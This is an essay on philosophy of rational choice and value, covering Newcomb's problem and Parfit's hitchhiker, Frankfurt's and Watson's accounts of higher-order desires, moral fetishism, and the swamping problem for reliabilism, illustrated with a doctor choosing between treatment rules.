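The complaint of unfairness goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Yudkowsky agrees that some problems are unfair in this way. For example, a being might pay people only if they chose by taking the alphabetically last of their options in English, and pay nothing to people who made the same choice for another reason. No theory of rational choice should have to do well there. He argues that Newcomb's predictor is different because it rewards people based only on which boxes they will take.

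Yudkowsky makes this precise by asking what one must know about an agent to work out what happens to her. In an action-determined problem, it is enough to know what she has done up to each point. In a decision-determined problem, one may also need to know what she will do in choices she has yet to face, but nothing else about her, such as her reasoning, genes or name. In Newcomb's problem, this information is needed twice, to work out whether the predictor fills the opaque box and whether she takes one box or both. Two procedures that lead to the same decision in a decision-determined problem have the same V(D).

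Records of how people fared can't establish that a problem is of this kind. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, nearly everyone chooses vaccine A and is ill for a week, while the few who choose vaccine B are ill for a month. But everyone who has tried B has a gene that makes it worse for them, and people without the gene would be ill for only a day. So far, people who decided alike have always fared alike, but the outcome depends on their genes as well as their decisions. Nozick's original problem doesn't qualify either, because the being cares how people choose. Nozick specified in a footnote that it leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to toss a coin, a detail Yudkowsky leaves out.

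Yudkowsky then describes an imaginary agent called Gloria, who works out the average result for people who make each decision and chooses the decision with the best average. In Newcomb's problem she compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box, without supposing that taking it changes what is inside. If Gloria knows how a decision-determined problem works, nobody can do better in it than her, because he defined her that way. Someone who follows causal decision theory does equally well in action-determined problems but can do worse in other decision-determined problems.

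He gives two reasons for thinking the wider class is fair. First, nobody gains or loses by reasoning in a particular way, so the problems don't favour one theory's followers as such. Second, the problems depend only on choices the agent really makes at some point, and those same choices determine what happens to her in an action-determined problem.

Accepting this can mean turning down money in plain view. Gibbard and Harper describe a version of the problem in which people open the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Of a million subjects, 10,000 have found a million dollars, and all but 100 of those have then left the $1,000. When asked why, they say that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking the $1,000, since the subject already knows whether the million is there.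 Gibbard and Harper think it would be absurd to leave it, and conclude that something is wrong with arguing from who gets rich. Gloria leaves the money. Yudkowsky replies that her choice seems absurd only by the standards of the theories people already hold, and that nobody could ever change theories if that settled the matter. He is right that the feeling of absurdity can't be decisive, but it doesn't seem to come only from a theory, since the subject can see both sums and wants as much money as possible.

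### What the loser envies

Richard Chappell (2010), in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, rejects the argument from envy. He asks us to imagine a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. People would be better off being irrational, but that wouldn't make their later choices any more reasonable. Like Parfit, Chappell separates the value of having a disposition from the rationality of acting on it, and he thinks Yudkowsky has confused the two. Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice. She would like to have a one-boxer's disposition while the predictor is looking, then take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

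A commenter on Chappell's post answered that the demon punishes the ritual of cognition itself. No decision would save its victims, so the case falls outside the problems Yudkowsky's theory is meant for. That seems a good answer to the demon case. Yudkowsky can also say that Rachel's wish would not work as a plan. He defines a person's type by what she ends up doing, whatever she resolves along the way, so someone who would change her mind at the last moment is a two-boxer, and the predictor will recognise 99 out of 100 such people.

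Neither answer deals with Chappell's other example, in which Joe ignores threats, like Parfit's threat-ignorer, and dies when a bomber threatens him by mistake. The bomber responds to what Joe would do and doesn't care why, so the fairness condition doesn't exclude this case. If such mistakes are rare enough, ignoring threats is the winning policy, even though Joe dies by following it. Yudkowsky has to hold either that Joe is right to let himself be blown up, as Gauthier once held about the coconut, or that an act can be irrational even if it belongs to the best policy. If he says the second about Joe, it is hard for him to object when Chappell says the same about Irene.

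Two-boxers can make a more basic objection, that the condition assumes what Yudkowsky needs to prove. The condition treats causal, evidential and alphabetical reasoners alike, but "the same problem" can mean two things. When Irene chooses, her options are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. When Rachel chooses, hers are $0 and $1,000. If a fair comparison requires people to have the same options when they choose, this one is unfair, and each of them would do better by taking the $1,000. If it requires only that the same decision would bring either of them the same result, the comparison is fair and Irene wins. Yudkowsky has good reasons for excluding demons and alphabetical rewards, but to conclude that one-boxing is rational, he must also assume that we should judge a decision by everything that depends on the agent's being someone who makes it, including a prediction made yesterday. Lewis and Joyce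 deny this, so using the condition alone would beg the question against them. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky claims that people who reason causally would wish they were Gloria, but says he hasn't shown that they are irrational.

### A lift out of the desert

Yudkowsky uses a case from Parfit to answer the many people who dismiss Newcomb's problem because they never expect to meet such a predictor. Your car has broken down at night in a desert, and you offer the only other driver a reward if he takes you home. You can't pay until you get there. You never do anything that you know will be worse for you, and paying once you are home would be worse for you, so you know you wouldn't pay. You are a hopeless liar, so the driver can see this and leaves you behind.

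In Yudkowsky's version, the driver is selfish, the trip costs him $20, and the reward is $100. He gains on average by rescuing you if he thinks you are more than 20 per cent likely to pay. He doesn't want to reward irrationality or care how you think. He could regard you as one of two kinds of sealed box, only one of which produces $100 when carried out of the desert.

One commenter on Chappell's post thought that cases like this need no new theory, because real drivers talk to each other and so your reputation gives you an ordinary causal reason to pay. Yudkowsky accepts the point about reputation. But people also judge strangers by a blush or a stammer, and he argues that if this influences the driver at all, causal decision theory gets the expected values wrong. Small influences often won't change what you should do, though. If Newcomb's predictor is right 50.01 per cent of the time, two-boxing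 is still better by $800 even on the evidential calculation. Yudkowsky also admits that the real case is not purely decision-determined, because some people blush more than others, and some sincerely believe that they will pay and then don't.

Most people would pay the driver, and would think it wrong not to. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, offers two explanations. To keep other motives out, it changes the story so that the rescuer is a perfect predictor who never speaks to you and rescues only people who will afterwards give it one cent. The first explanation is that the survivor values the rescuer's getting the cent for its own sake. The second is that she cares only about herself but decides by a procedure that can get a person out of the desert, since anyone who decided differently is still there. The author thinks both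 explanations fit the same observations, but prefers the second because it assumes less. Both assume that survivors decide in a way that gets them rescued, and only the first adds that they care about the rescuer.

On this account, natural selection works like the rescuer, since people exist only because their ancestors were disposed to do certain things at their own expense. Moral feelings would then be a way of recognizing that an act can be the best policy even when it will cause no future benefit. The author is willing to extend this to parents, who might care only for themselves yet follow a decision procedure that makes them look after their children.

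But the explanations imply different behavior in other cases. Suppose another driver takes the survivor home without wondering whether she will pay. If she cares about benefits to people who rescue her, she has as much reason to give him the cent as she had to give it to the first driver. If she is selfish and decides as Gloria does, she will keep it, because her rescue didn't depend on her paying. Most people would probably feel that they owed the second driver something too, which suggests gratitude. One could instead say that the survivor has a very narrow final value, that of paying only those rescuers who predicted that she would pay. She would then behave exactly like the selfish person with the special procedure, so we couldn't tell from her conduct which she was.

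A commenter on the post preferred to leave decision theory alone and assume that evolution had shaped what people want, making them dislike breaking promises and unable to lie well. If breaking her word is worse for the hitchhiker than losing $100, causal decision theory already recommends that she pay. This can't explain payment in the post's version, where nobody promises anything, but it is plausible for ordinary hitchhikers. An explanation based on what people want is even more plausible for parents, who look for whatever will help their children and change their methods when something else works better, as people do with things they care about for their own sake. The post even attributes parental care to selection against parents who lacked a strong enough "built-in desire" to provide it, which sounds like a final value.

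None of this removes Parfit's puzzle, because he specified that his hitchhiker never does what will be worse for him. Ordinary people may escape the desert because of what they value, but an agent without those values can escape only if he decides differently. The question is still whether it would be rational for him to pay once he was home.

### Testing theories by their success

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, tries to better justify the appeal to winning. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests whether a drug works. Both change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see what follows, though the decision theorist's trials are imagined. He finds a precedent in Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same one. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either, so players who follow it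 choose at random and match half the time. But a large majority of people choose heads. If 80 per cent do, two of them will match 68 per cent of the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule people can find is rational, whatever its justification.

Greene points out that we could vary either of two things in Newcomb's problem. If we vary the act and hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, two-boxing always yields $1,000 more. If we instead vary the decision theory people use, starting before the prediction, those whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get $1,000,000, and those whose theory recommends two-boxing tend to get $1,000. Both comparisons measure causal effects, so Greene thinks the usual description of the dispute, as one between causal and evidential expected utility, is a distraction.

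He says that in a proper trial, agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation, and the rewards must not depend on which theory someone holds, which is close to Yudkowsky's condition. If a demon kills everyone who accepts causal decision theory, that doesn't count against the theory, just as poisoning the patients who received a flu treatment wouldn't count against the treatment. Success does not favour evidential decision theory in general either. In a smoking case like the gum case, neither the act nor the theory affects who gets the disease, so people who abstain only miss the pleasure. And when agents can see inside both boxes, evidential reasoners take the extra $1,000 and end up as poor as causal ones.

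Greene tests theories rather than acts because a person can fail through false beliefs, weakness or bad luck, and it would be odd if being rational were one more handicap. He also thinks two-boxers shouldn't play down the result by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, because what it rewards is one-boxing. If they are right about what is rational, he thinks they should accept that rational people do worse in Newcomb's problem.

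Greene finds no existing theory fully satisfactory. He says Gauthier doesn't specify when an agent should evaluate her plans, and in Newcomb's problem what she should do depends on whether she evaluates them before or after the prediction. Edward McClennen's resolute chooser sticks to her resolutions, but she can't have made one if the problem takes her by surprise. Christopher Meacham would have her follow the strategy she would have chosen before she had any evidence, but Greene doubts that anyone could say how probable she would then have considered it that the prediction had yet to be made. He suggests that functional decision theory, a newer proposal, might avoid this difficulty.

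Two-boxers have a reply to the whole approach. Wells describes a game with the same boxes, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people usually take one box and others usually take both. One-boxers get far richer, but because of their eyes, and each wastes $1,000. Now suppose Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. According to Wells, these one-boxers get rich because of that property, just as the others got rich because of their eyes, and their success is no evidence that they chose well.

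The comparison depends on whether the property is as independent of a person's way of deciding as her eye colour is. If we taught people a new decision theory before the scan, their eyes would stay the same, but the property might change, or else the predictor would stop being reliable. This difference is decisive for Greene. Wells thinks it is irrelevant because people can't alter what the scan found by the time they choose. Greene accepts that if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can influence it. He says a trial would then test whatever produced her rather than her rationality. This limit is natural for someone who cares about causes, but it means his argument gives her no reason to take one box if the prediction was made early enough.

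Other philosophers have drawn more modest conclusions. Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality*, defends Lewis's view that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether causal decision theory is right. In *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue by Gallow, a two-boxer complains that the one-boxer had more money in front of her. He comes to think that rational people stand out by how much wealth they create in the long run, not by how much they have. A one-boxer could accept that measure and still claim that her way of deciding created the million.

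Wells thinks success does show something when everyone has an equal chance, and he gives an example in which it counts against evidential decision theory. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box free, which is worth $1,000 on average, or pay $3,000 for it, which loses $2,000 on average. A predictor then guesses whether you will pay for the box. If it holds the cheque and he expects you to take it free, he turns a light on. If it holds the bill and he expects you to pay for it, he leaves the light off. Otherwise he tosses another coin to decide whether to turn the light on. You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

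If the predictor is never wrong, the evidential values after looking are as follows.

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Whatever the light shows, evidential decision theory recommends paying for a box that is available free. Someone who follows the theory can foresee this and, before looking, would rather take the box free, so she gives up $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. She then takes the box and loses $1,000 on average overall. Someone who follows causal decision theory looks, takes the box free, and gains $1,000. Both had the same chance of finding the cheque, so the evidential reasoner can't blame her losses on worse opportunities. The example doesn't count against Greene, though, because the prediction affects only the light, and a theory chosen for its success would also recommend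 looking and taking the box free.

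## Caring about what one cares about, from 1971

Yudkowsky's agent who cares about reasoning causally for its own sake gives up $979,000 to keep doing so. She might wish she didn't care about it, because she could then take one box without losing anything she valued, and that wish would be a desire about one of her own desires.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based a theory of personhood on desires of this kind in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Watson (1982) reprinted in the collection *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. More often, people want a particular desire to be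 the one that moves them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

Frankfurt compares two addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to it. Both may want to take the drug and also want to refrain. The unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to win, and he struggles against the craving. The other addict doesn't care which desire wins. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by his craving. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, along with small children and animals, and he denies that wantons are persons in the sense that interests him.

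The unwilling addict's craving and his desire to refrain are both his, since both are in his mind. But Frankfurt thinks that by siding with the desire to refrain, the addict identifies himself with it and makes it more truly his own. This is why the addict can meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will.

### One more desire

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a second-order volition should have this effect, given that it is only a desire. The unwilling addict has a craving, a desire to refrain, and a desire that the desire to refrain should win. The third is one more competing desire, and Frankfurt hasn't explained why it settles where the addict stands. A person could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. A third-order desire might support the second-order one, but Watson could ask the same question about it. So either each desire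 gets its authority from the next one up, without end, or some desire has authority that nobody has explained.

Frankfurt's theory is especially vulnerable to this objection because he puts no limit on how people form second-order volitions. He says they may do so capriciously and without serious thought about what is at stake. An addict who sided with one of his desires on a whim would then identify with it just as much as an addict who had thought about it for years.

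Frankfurt had foreseen that the series could go on forever. He said common sense or tiredness usually stops it, but a person can also stop it without being arbitrary, by committing himself decisively. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he wants to want this, he can answer that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson replies that if being decisive only means refusing to go any higher, it is still arbitrary. This seems right. A man can't give his desires authority by deciding that he has no more questions about them, just as a doctor can't make a badly designed trial reliable by resolving not to look into its design.

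Watson's own account begins with the difference between desiring a thing and valuing it. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child sees no value in drowning him, not even a little value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, define a good life. Her act is unfree when a desire moves her in spite of those values and she can't prevent it.

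On this account, people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires should win. Suppose the unwilling addict thinks he should stay off the drug because his children need him. Their need is also a reason for him to want his desire to refrain to win. His second-order volition comes from his judgement about the drug, so it doesn't have to give that judgement any authority.

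One can still ask why a person's values should have authority over her other desires. Watson answers that she can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values, and that someone who rejected them all would have no standpoint from which to act. This explains why she must have some values, but it doesn't show that hers are worth having. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson raises a related difficulty about where people's attitudes come from. The citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state has conditioned from birth, might act on the desires they want to act on. Watson admits that this difficulty affects his own theory as well as Frankfurt's.

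### Whether Frankfurt's later replies end the series

Frankfurt returned to the problem several times, and *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) discusses two of his attempts. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt conceded that his remarks about decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and he compared the person who commits himself to someone adding up a column of figures. She can always add it up again, but if she keeps getting the same total and has no reason to expect a different one, stopping is not arbitrary. Likewise, a person can stop examining his desires when he finds no conflict among them and expects to find none.

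This improves on the earlier reply because stopping now depends on something besides the decision to stop. But the comparison with arithmetic is limited. Getting the same total twice is evidence that the sum is right because there is a correct total whatever anyone thinks. Harmony among a man's desires is evidence that he is right to have them only if there is also something he ought to want, and it may exist only because he has never met anyone who disagreed with him.

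In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt proposed that the series ends when a person is satisfied with his desires, which means that he has no tendency to change them. Satisfaction needs nothing further to support it because it is only the absence of that tendency. If it were another belief, feeling or act of approval, he would have to be satisfied with that too, and the series would start again.

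Peeters agrees that this stops the series but thinks it makes the person too passive. Someone who does nothing about his desires, and has no inclination to, looks much like a wanton. The philosopher David Velleman objected that a depressed person may have no inclination to change because he has no energy. Frankfurt could exclude these people, since he also required the lack of inclination to come from some reflection on one's own state. But then he needs to say what kind of reflection is good enough, and he had hoped that being satisfied would make further endorsement unnecessary.

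*Harry Frankfurt on identification and identity* (Enríquez, 2017) traces how objections by Watson, Velleman and others led Frankfurt away from acts that people control and towards commitments they can't help having. These commitments are central to *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2005), where he distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. A man may want to flick away a crumb, but he wouldn't mind if the desire disappeared. If he cares about something, he wants to go on wanting it, and he will try to revive the desire if it starts to fade. Caring therefore involves a second-order desire, but under this definition he need not care about that desire too.

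Frankfurt finds another regress in the idea that some things are important in themselves. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since many differences are trivial. So we can't tell whether anything is important until we can tell whether something else is. Frankfurt's solution is that a thing is important to a person only because of what she already cares about. What she cares about is a matter of fact, so she doesn't have to establish its importance first. She also can't control some of what she cares about. Parents' love for their children doesn't usually come from noticing how valuable the children are, and parents can't stop loving them by deciding to.

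These replies end the series if we want to know where a person stands. If the unwilling addict came to accept his craving completely, he would no longer be divided, and we could say so without knowing his fourth-order desires. But the replies don't settle whether he is right to accept the craving, and Frankfurt doesn't claim that they do. He thinks that a person who suspended all her concerns couldn't even begin to work out what to care about. That may be true, but it gives no reason to prefer the concerns she happens to have, and someone with very different concerns could defend them in the same way.

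### From patients to rules to character

The doctor could build a series like this from her attachment to rule A. She cares about her patients, and so about the rule that saves them. She may also care about being a doctor who cares about the rule, and about remaining a person who wants to be that kind of doctor. Whether these higher levels of caring harm her depends on what purpose they serve.

Suppose a doctor saves 90 patients in 100 when she follows rule A and 80 in 100 when she improvises. If she cares about the rule, she always follows it. If she doesn't, she follows it half the time and saves 85. Even if she cares about the rule now, there is a 1 in 5 chance that she will have stopped by the time the next hundred patients arrive. Wanting to go on caring would remove that risk, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that she will lose this want unless she also wants to keep it.

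| What the doctor has now | Expected lives saved per 100 |
|---|---|
| No concern for rule A | 85 |
| Concern for rule A | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 85 = 89 |
| A desire to go on caring about it | 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 89 = 89.9 |
| A desire to keep that desire | 90 |

The three additions are worth 4, 0.9 and 0.1 lives, and their total of 5 is just the difference between following the rule half the time and following it always. Her character is useful, but its value is already included in the 90 lives. Because the gains shrink at each higher level and thinking takes effort, she will soon reach a level that isn't worth considering. An endless series would cause no problem, because every level gets its value from the patients and none depends on the level above.

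The doctor should also be ready to give up the higher levels when the facts change. If researchers improve rule B until it saves 95, a doctor who wanted to care about A only for her patients' sake will want to stop caring about it. She may find this difficult, because an attachment strong enough to make her follow A every time may not fade when she wants it to. Railton allows Juan strong attachments on the condition that he would change his life if he found it indefensible, which assumes that people can still revise such attachments.

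Suppose the doctor thinks she may not act on a concern until she has approved of it. She then won't treat her patients, though she cares about them, until she has approved of caring about them. Her approval is also an attitude, so by her own standard it doesn't count until she has approved of it too. This series is vicious, like the chain of people who lent Anne sugar, because no approval has authority of its own to pass on.

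She can escape by giving up the demand for approval. If she follows Watson, she will act on her judgement that the patients' lives are worth saving, whether or not she has a desire about that judgement. Frankfurt would tell her that she can't help caring about them and needs no permission. Peeters also mentions accepting an endless series of desires, as Peter Klein accepts an endless series of reasons, but rejects this because people who kept moving up the series would lose track of what they really want. But Klein requires only that another reason always be available, not that anybody go through them all. The doctor might likewise be disposed to approve of her concerns at any level if someone asked. That would be harmless, but it wouldn't answer Watson's objection, since it is easy to be disposed to approve of everything one already wants.

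### Wishing to have other preferences

People sometimes prefer one thing but would prefer to prefer another, and it isn't obvious which preference they should act on. In 1992 Alfred Mele considered a version of decision theory in which the second-order preference overrides the first-order one. A more modest proposal is that the second-order preference adds some weight to the option it favours.

There is a good argument against both proposals. Suppose a woman has $1,000, and saving it is worth 10 to her while spending it is worth 6. She envies people who enjoy spending, and becoming one of them would be worth 5. If her second-order preference overrides her first-order one, she should spend the money. If it instead adds a bonus of 5 to spending, she should still spend it, because spending is then worth 11. But if spending the money wouldn't change her tastes, she would give up the savings she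 wanted without getting any closer to being the person she would like to be.

The wish gives her a reason to do things that would change her. If spending the money has a probability p of turning her into someone who enjoys spending, it is worth 6 + 5p to her, and she should spend it only if p is greater than 0.8. A holiday with extravagant friends might be a cheaper way to get the same result. She should treat having a certain preference as one more thing she can want, and rank it with the others. That ranking then affects her choice only if an option would change her present preferences or help preserve them.

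The unwilling addict, who may look like a counterexample, probably hates the drug because it is ruining his health and his family. Those are reasons to refrain whatever he wants to want, which would explain why it seems natural that he should do what his second-order volition favours. Resisting today may also weaken the craving, and so change his first-order desires. If neither is true, and he merely has an unexplained wish to be moved by a different desire, it is much less clear that the wish should decide the matter. People sometimes conclude that they should get rid of the second-order desire instead, as when a man who loves trashy novels and wishes he didn't realises that the wish is only spoiling his evenings.

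The same argument applies to preferences about how one decides, including a preference for running one algorithm over another. When the allergic patient arrives, our doctor's wish to be someone who follows rule A is no reason to give him the drug, unless making an exception today would weaken her commitment to the rule. In that case, which is Railton's rare exception, she has to weigh the patient she can save now against those she might lose later.

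### Caring about doing right as such

A person might also care about meeting the correct standard, whatever it turns out to be. Michael Smith, who wrote with Pettit on global consequentialism, argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people don't care in this way. He relied on an ambiguity in the claim that someone wants to do what is right. It can mean that she wants to do things that are in fact right, such as helping a neighbour or telling the truth (the *de re* reading), or that she wants to do whatever is right, under that description (the *de dicto* reading).

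Smith's target was externalism, the view that someone can judge an act to be right without being motivated at all to do it. Bosco (2025), in *La motivazione “de dicto” è manifestamente inutile?*, re-examines the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes as well. If a friend convinces her that she ought to vote for a different party, she comes to want to vote for it.
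2. Internalists can explain this by the judgement itself, since they think that moral judgements motivate people who are good or rational.
3. Externalists need another source for the new motivation, so they have to suppose that she already had a desire to do whatever is right.
4. Her concern for other people would then derive from that desire. But good people care directly about others' welfare, justice and equality, and someone who cared about them only because it was right to do so would have made a fetish of morality.

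Smith compared this person to Williams's husband, who has "one thought too many". If a friend visits you in hospital, you would probably be disappointed to learn that he came because it was right, and that your illness mattered to him only because it made visiting right.

Externalists can accept this about the friend and reject the third step or the fourth. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on moral fetishism*, rejects both. He denies that wanting to do right as such is fetishism, and that it is always morally better to care directly about the things that are right. He also argues that externalists can explain why motivation follows judgement without supposing that good people have a basic desire to do what is right. For example, if the voter's sympathies often change first and her moral judgement follows them, she doesn't need a separate desire to bring her motivation into line.

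An externalist might also say that good people have both kinds of concern. Your friend could care about you and also want to do right, so that he would still visit when he was tired and irritable. Smith's defenders can answer that this doesn't cover the voter's case. Before the argument she had no direct concern for whatever the new party stands for, so at first her new motivation has to come from her desire to do right. But she could later acquire a direct concern, much as Railton's tennis player came to love the game, and it would be harsh to call her a fetishist if this took only a few weeks.

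Bosco points to cases in which the desire to do right as such enables a person to act well despite strong non-moral reasons to do otherwise. Suppose a man has to give evidence against a business partner he likes, on behalf of a customer he can't stand. His direct concerns all favour keeping quiet. If he testifies because it is right, calling him morally defective seems perverse. It might be better still if he felt some concern for the customer, but then his fault is lacking that concern, and his desire to do right makes up for it.

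The same accusation now appears in a dispute about which acts deserve moral praise. On Kant's view, an act deserves praise when a person does it because it is right. According to Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, this has in recent years given way to the view that the person must act for the reasons that make the act right. One popular argument for the change is that Kant's view is fetishistic. If Lillehammer and Bosco are right about Smith's original argument, this argument will need other support.

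In *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, Aboodi defends the desire to do right as such by asking what makes people reconsider their most basic moral beliefs. Someone who believes that only human suffering matters may sometimes have good reason to ask whether she is mistaken. Her concern for humans won't lead her to ask, and she doesn't yet care directly about animals. To ask, she needs to want to do what is right even if it differs from what she now believes is right.

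A doctor could also make a fetish of method, if she cared about deciding correctly and cared about her patients only because a correct method takes them into account. By Aboodi's argument, she has less excuse for this than someone reconsidering their basic moral beliefs. Concern for her patients is enough to make her ask whether rule B would save more of them than rule A. She needs the more abstract concern only when she begins to doubt whether saving the most patients is the right aim, which survival rates can't settle.

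## Whether a process has value beyond its results, from 1997

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* explains a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. A true belief about the road to the town of Larissa will get a traveller there just as well as knowledge will, yet people value knowledge more. If the difference lies in how the traveller came by the belief, it is hard to see why that should matter to someone who only wants to arrive.

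The puzzle is especially awkward for reliabilists. *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (Goldman and Olsson, 2009) defends a simple version of their view, on which a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. A reliable process is one that mostly leads to true beliefs, such as looking at something nearby in good light. Reliabilists usually add a condition to exclude coincidences, but Goldman and Olsson mostly leave it out, because they think it would be unfortunate for the theory if reliability itself added nothing to the value of knowledge.

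In 1997 Ward Jones objected that reliabilism explains why we value good methods but not why we value the true beliefs they produce more than other true beliefs. We want good methods because we want the truth, and once we have a true belief, the method has already served that purpose.

### A good cup of espresso

Linda Zagzebski made the point in 2003 with a coffee machine. A reliable machine is worth having because it usually makes good espresso, but if two cups taste equally good, the one from the reliable machine is no better. The argument against reliabilism has the same form:

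1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process has produced.
2. If a belief is true, its having come from a reliable process does not make it more valuable.
3. So knowledge is no more valuable than a true belief from an unreliable process.

Philosophers call this the swamping argument, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Most of them find the conclusion hard to believe and reject the first step, reliabilism. Goldman and Olsson instead examine the assumption behind the second step. Just as the cups are equally good if taste is all that matters in coffee, the beliefs are equally good if truth is all that matters in inquiry, a view they call veritism. The argument therefore also applies to someone who thinks that knowledge requires good evidence rather than a reliable process, if the only reason to want good evidence is that it leads to truth.

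Jonathan Kvanvig reached the same conclusion by a different route. He assumed that a belief produced by a reliable process is just a belief that was likely to be true. A beautiful painting, he wrote in 2003, is no better for also being likely to be beautiful, because that likelihood matters only because of the beauty. By the same principle, a true belief is no better for also being likely to be true. Goldman and Olsson reply that reliability isn't the same as likelihood. A heavy smoker who reads in his tea leaves that he will get lung cancer has used an unreliable method, but his belief may well be likely to be true.

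They also think Kvanvig's principle is too broad. Suppose you can have $1,000 either alone or with a lottery ticket that has a 10 per cent chance of winning another $1,000. A chance of money is valuable only because money is, so the principle seems to imply that the ticket adds nothing, although it is worth $100 on average. Kvanvig is right that nobody should count the same good twice, but the ticket gives you a chance of a different $1,000.

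### The next fork in the road

Goldman and Olsson's first reply to the swamping argument is that reliability resembles the ticket. Suppose a driver on the way to Larissa has only a navigation system to guide her at two forks, and at the first it correctly tells her to turn right. A reliable system is right 95 times in 100, and an unreliable one 50 times in 100. She has the same true belief at the first fork with either system. But her chance of being right again at the second fork is 0.95 if she knew the way at the first because her system is reliable, and only 0.5 if an unreliable system happened to be right.

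This advantage depends on four facts. People tend to face the same kind of problem more than once. The method they used last time is usually still available. They usually use it again if nothing seemed to go wrong. A method that is reliable in one situation also tends to be reliable in similar ones. If each of the first three has a probability of 0.9, and the systems perform as well as before, the chance of another true belief from the same system is 0.9³ × 0.95, or about 0.69, for the reliable system and 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36, for the unreliable one. If the driver drops the system into a river after the first fork, both chances fall to zero, so knowing the way had no more value than guessing it.

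Goldman and Olsson accept this. They claim that knowledge is normally more valuable than true belief, just as money is normally good to have although robbers kill some people for it. Kvanvig and Wayne Riggs wanted an explanation of why it is always more valuable. Richard Swinburne, who had made the swamping argument himself, accepted "almost always". People's ordinary opinions about knowledge probably aren't precise enough to settle which view is right.

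A harder objection is that the first belief seems to play no part in this explanation. Suppose the reliable system makes one of its rare mistakes at the first fork. The driver now believes something false, but her chance of being right at the second fork is still 0.95. She benefits from having a good navigation system, and her knowledge at the first fork was at most a sign that she had one. Goldman and Olsson can reply that they never claimed that one good cup of espresso causes the next. They compare a situation in which a person knows with one in which she has only a true belief, and they say that the first is normally better. That seems correct, but it also seems not to answer Zagzebski's point, since she was comparing two cups of espresso rather than the situations in which they were made.

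Other critics focus on the assumption that people will use the method again. Reliabilists are externalists about knowledge, so they think a person can know something without having any idea whether her method is good. If she reuses a method because she thinks it has served her well, the explanation depends partly on her opinion of the method. Olsson (2009) answered critics of the first reply in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*. *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem* (2023) returned to the four assumptions because Olsson and Goldman had not shown that an externalist could accept them. Habit may be enough for the reply to work. A dog that has found its bone where it remembered burying it will rely on its memory next time, presumably without judging whether its memory is reliable.

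According to the first reply, a reliable process has no value beyond its results, but more of those results count, including future ones. V(D) likewise averages over all the situations to which a procedure applies. A doctor who accepted this reply would have good reason to prefer curing today's patient by rule A to curing him by a lucky guess, but only because of the rule's results for future patients.

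### Means that become ends

Olsson prefers the first reply, while Goldman prefers a second, in which reliable processes acquire a value of their own. Its first part is that people value things partly for the type they belong to. Money is useful because people can usually buy enjoyable things with it, and they regard any particular banknote as valuable even if its owner never spends it or gets no pleasure from what it buys. Similarly, people may value each use of a reliable process because such processes generally lead to truth, even if that particular use doesn't.

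Goldman and Olsson show that this isn't enough, using an objection they credit to Dennis Whitcomb. Aspirin generally relieves headaches, so taking it is a valuable type of act. But if your headache is going to stop anyway, nobody thinks the relief would be better if an aspirin had caused it. The value of the type of act adds nothing to the value of the relief.

The second part is a psychological hypothesis that Goldman and Olsson call value autonomization. People first value some things as means and later come to value them independently. Their main example is good motives. We may first have valued the wish to help others because it leads people to help. Now we think well of someone who tries to help and fails, and we think a kind act is better if it came from kindness than from a wish to impress the neighbours. So the value of the motive adds to the value of the act. If people have come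 to value reliable processes in the same way, knowledge is worth more than true belief alone, because it includes both a true belief and a reliable process, which people value independently.

Goldman and Olsson admit that nobody has tested the hypothesis rigorously. They also don't say why people would come to value reliable processes independently but not aspirin, although both work in the same way and most people have long experience of both. The comparison with motives is inconclusive, because a kind motive may have been good in itself from the start. Someone who wishes us well has an attitude to us that we can welcome even if we have never noticed that people like him are useful, whereas a navigation system has no attitude to the driver.

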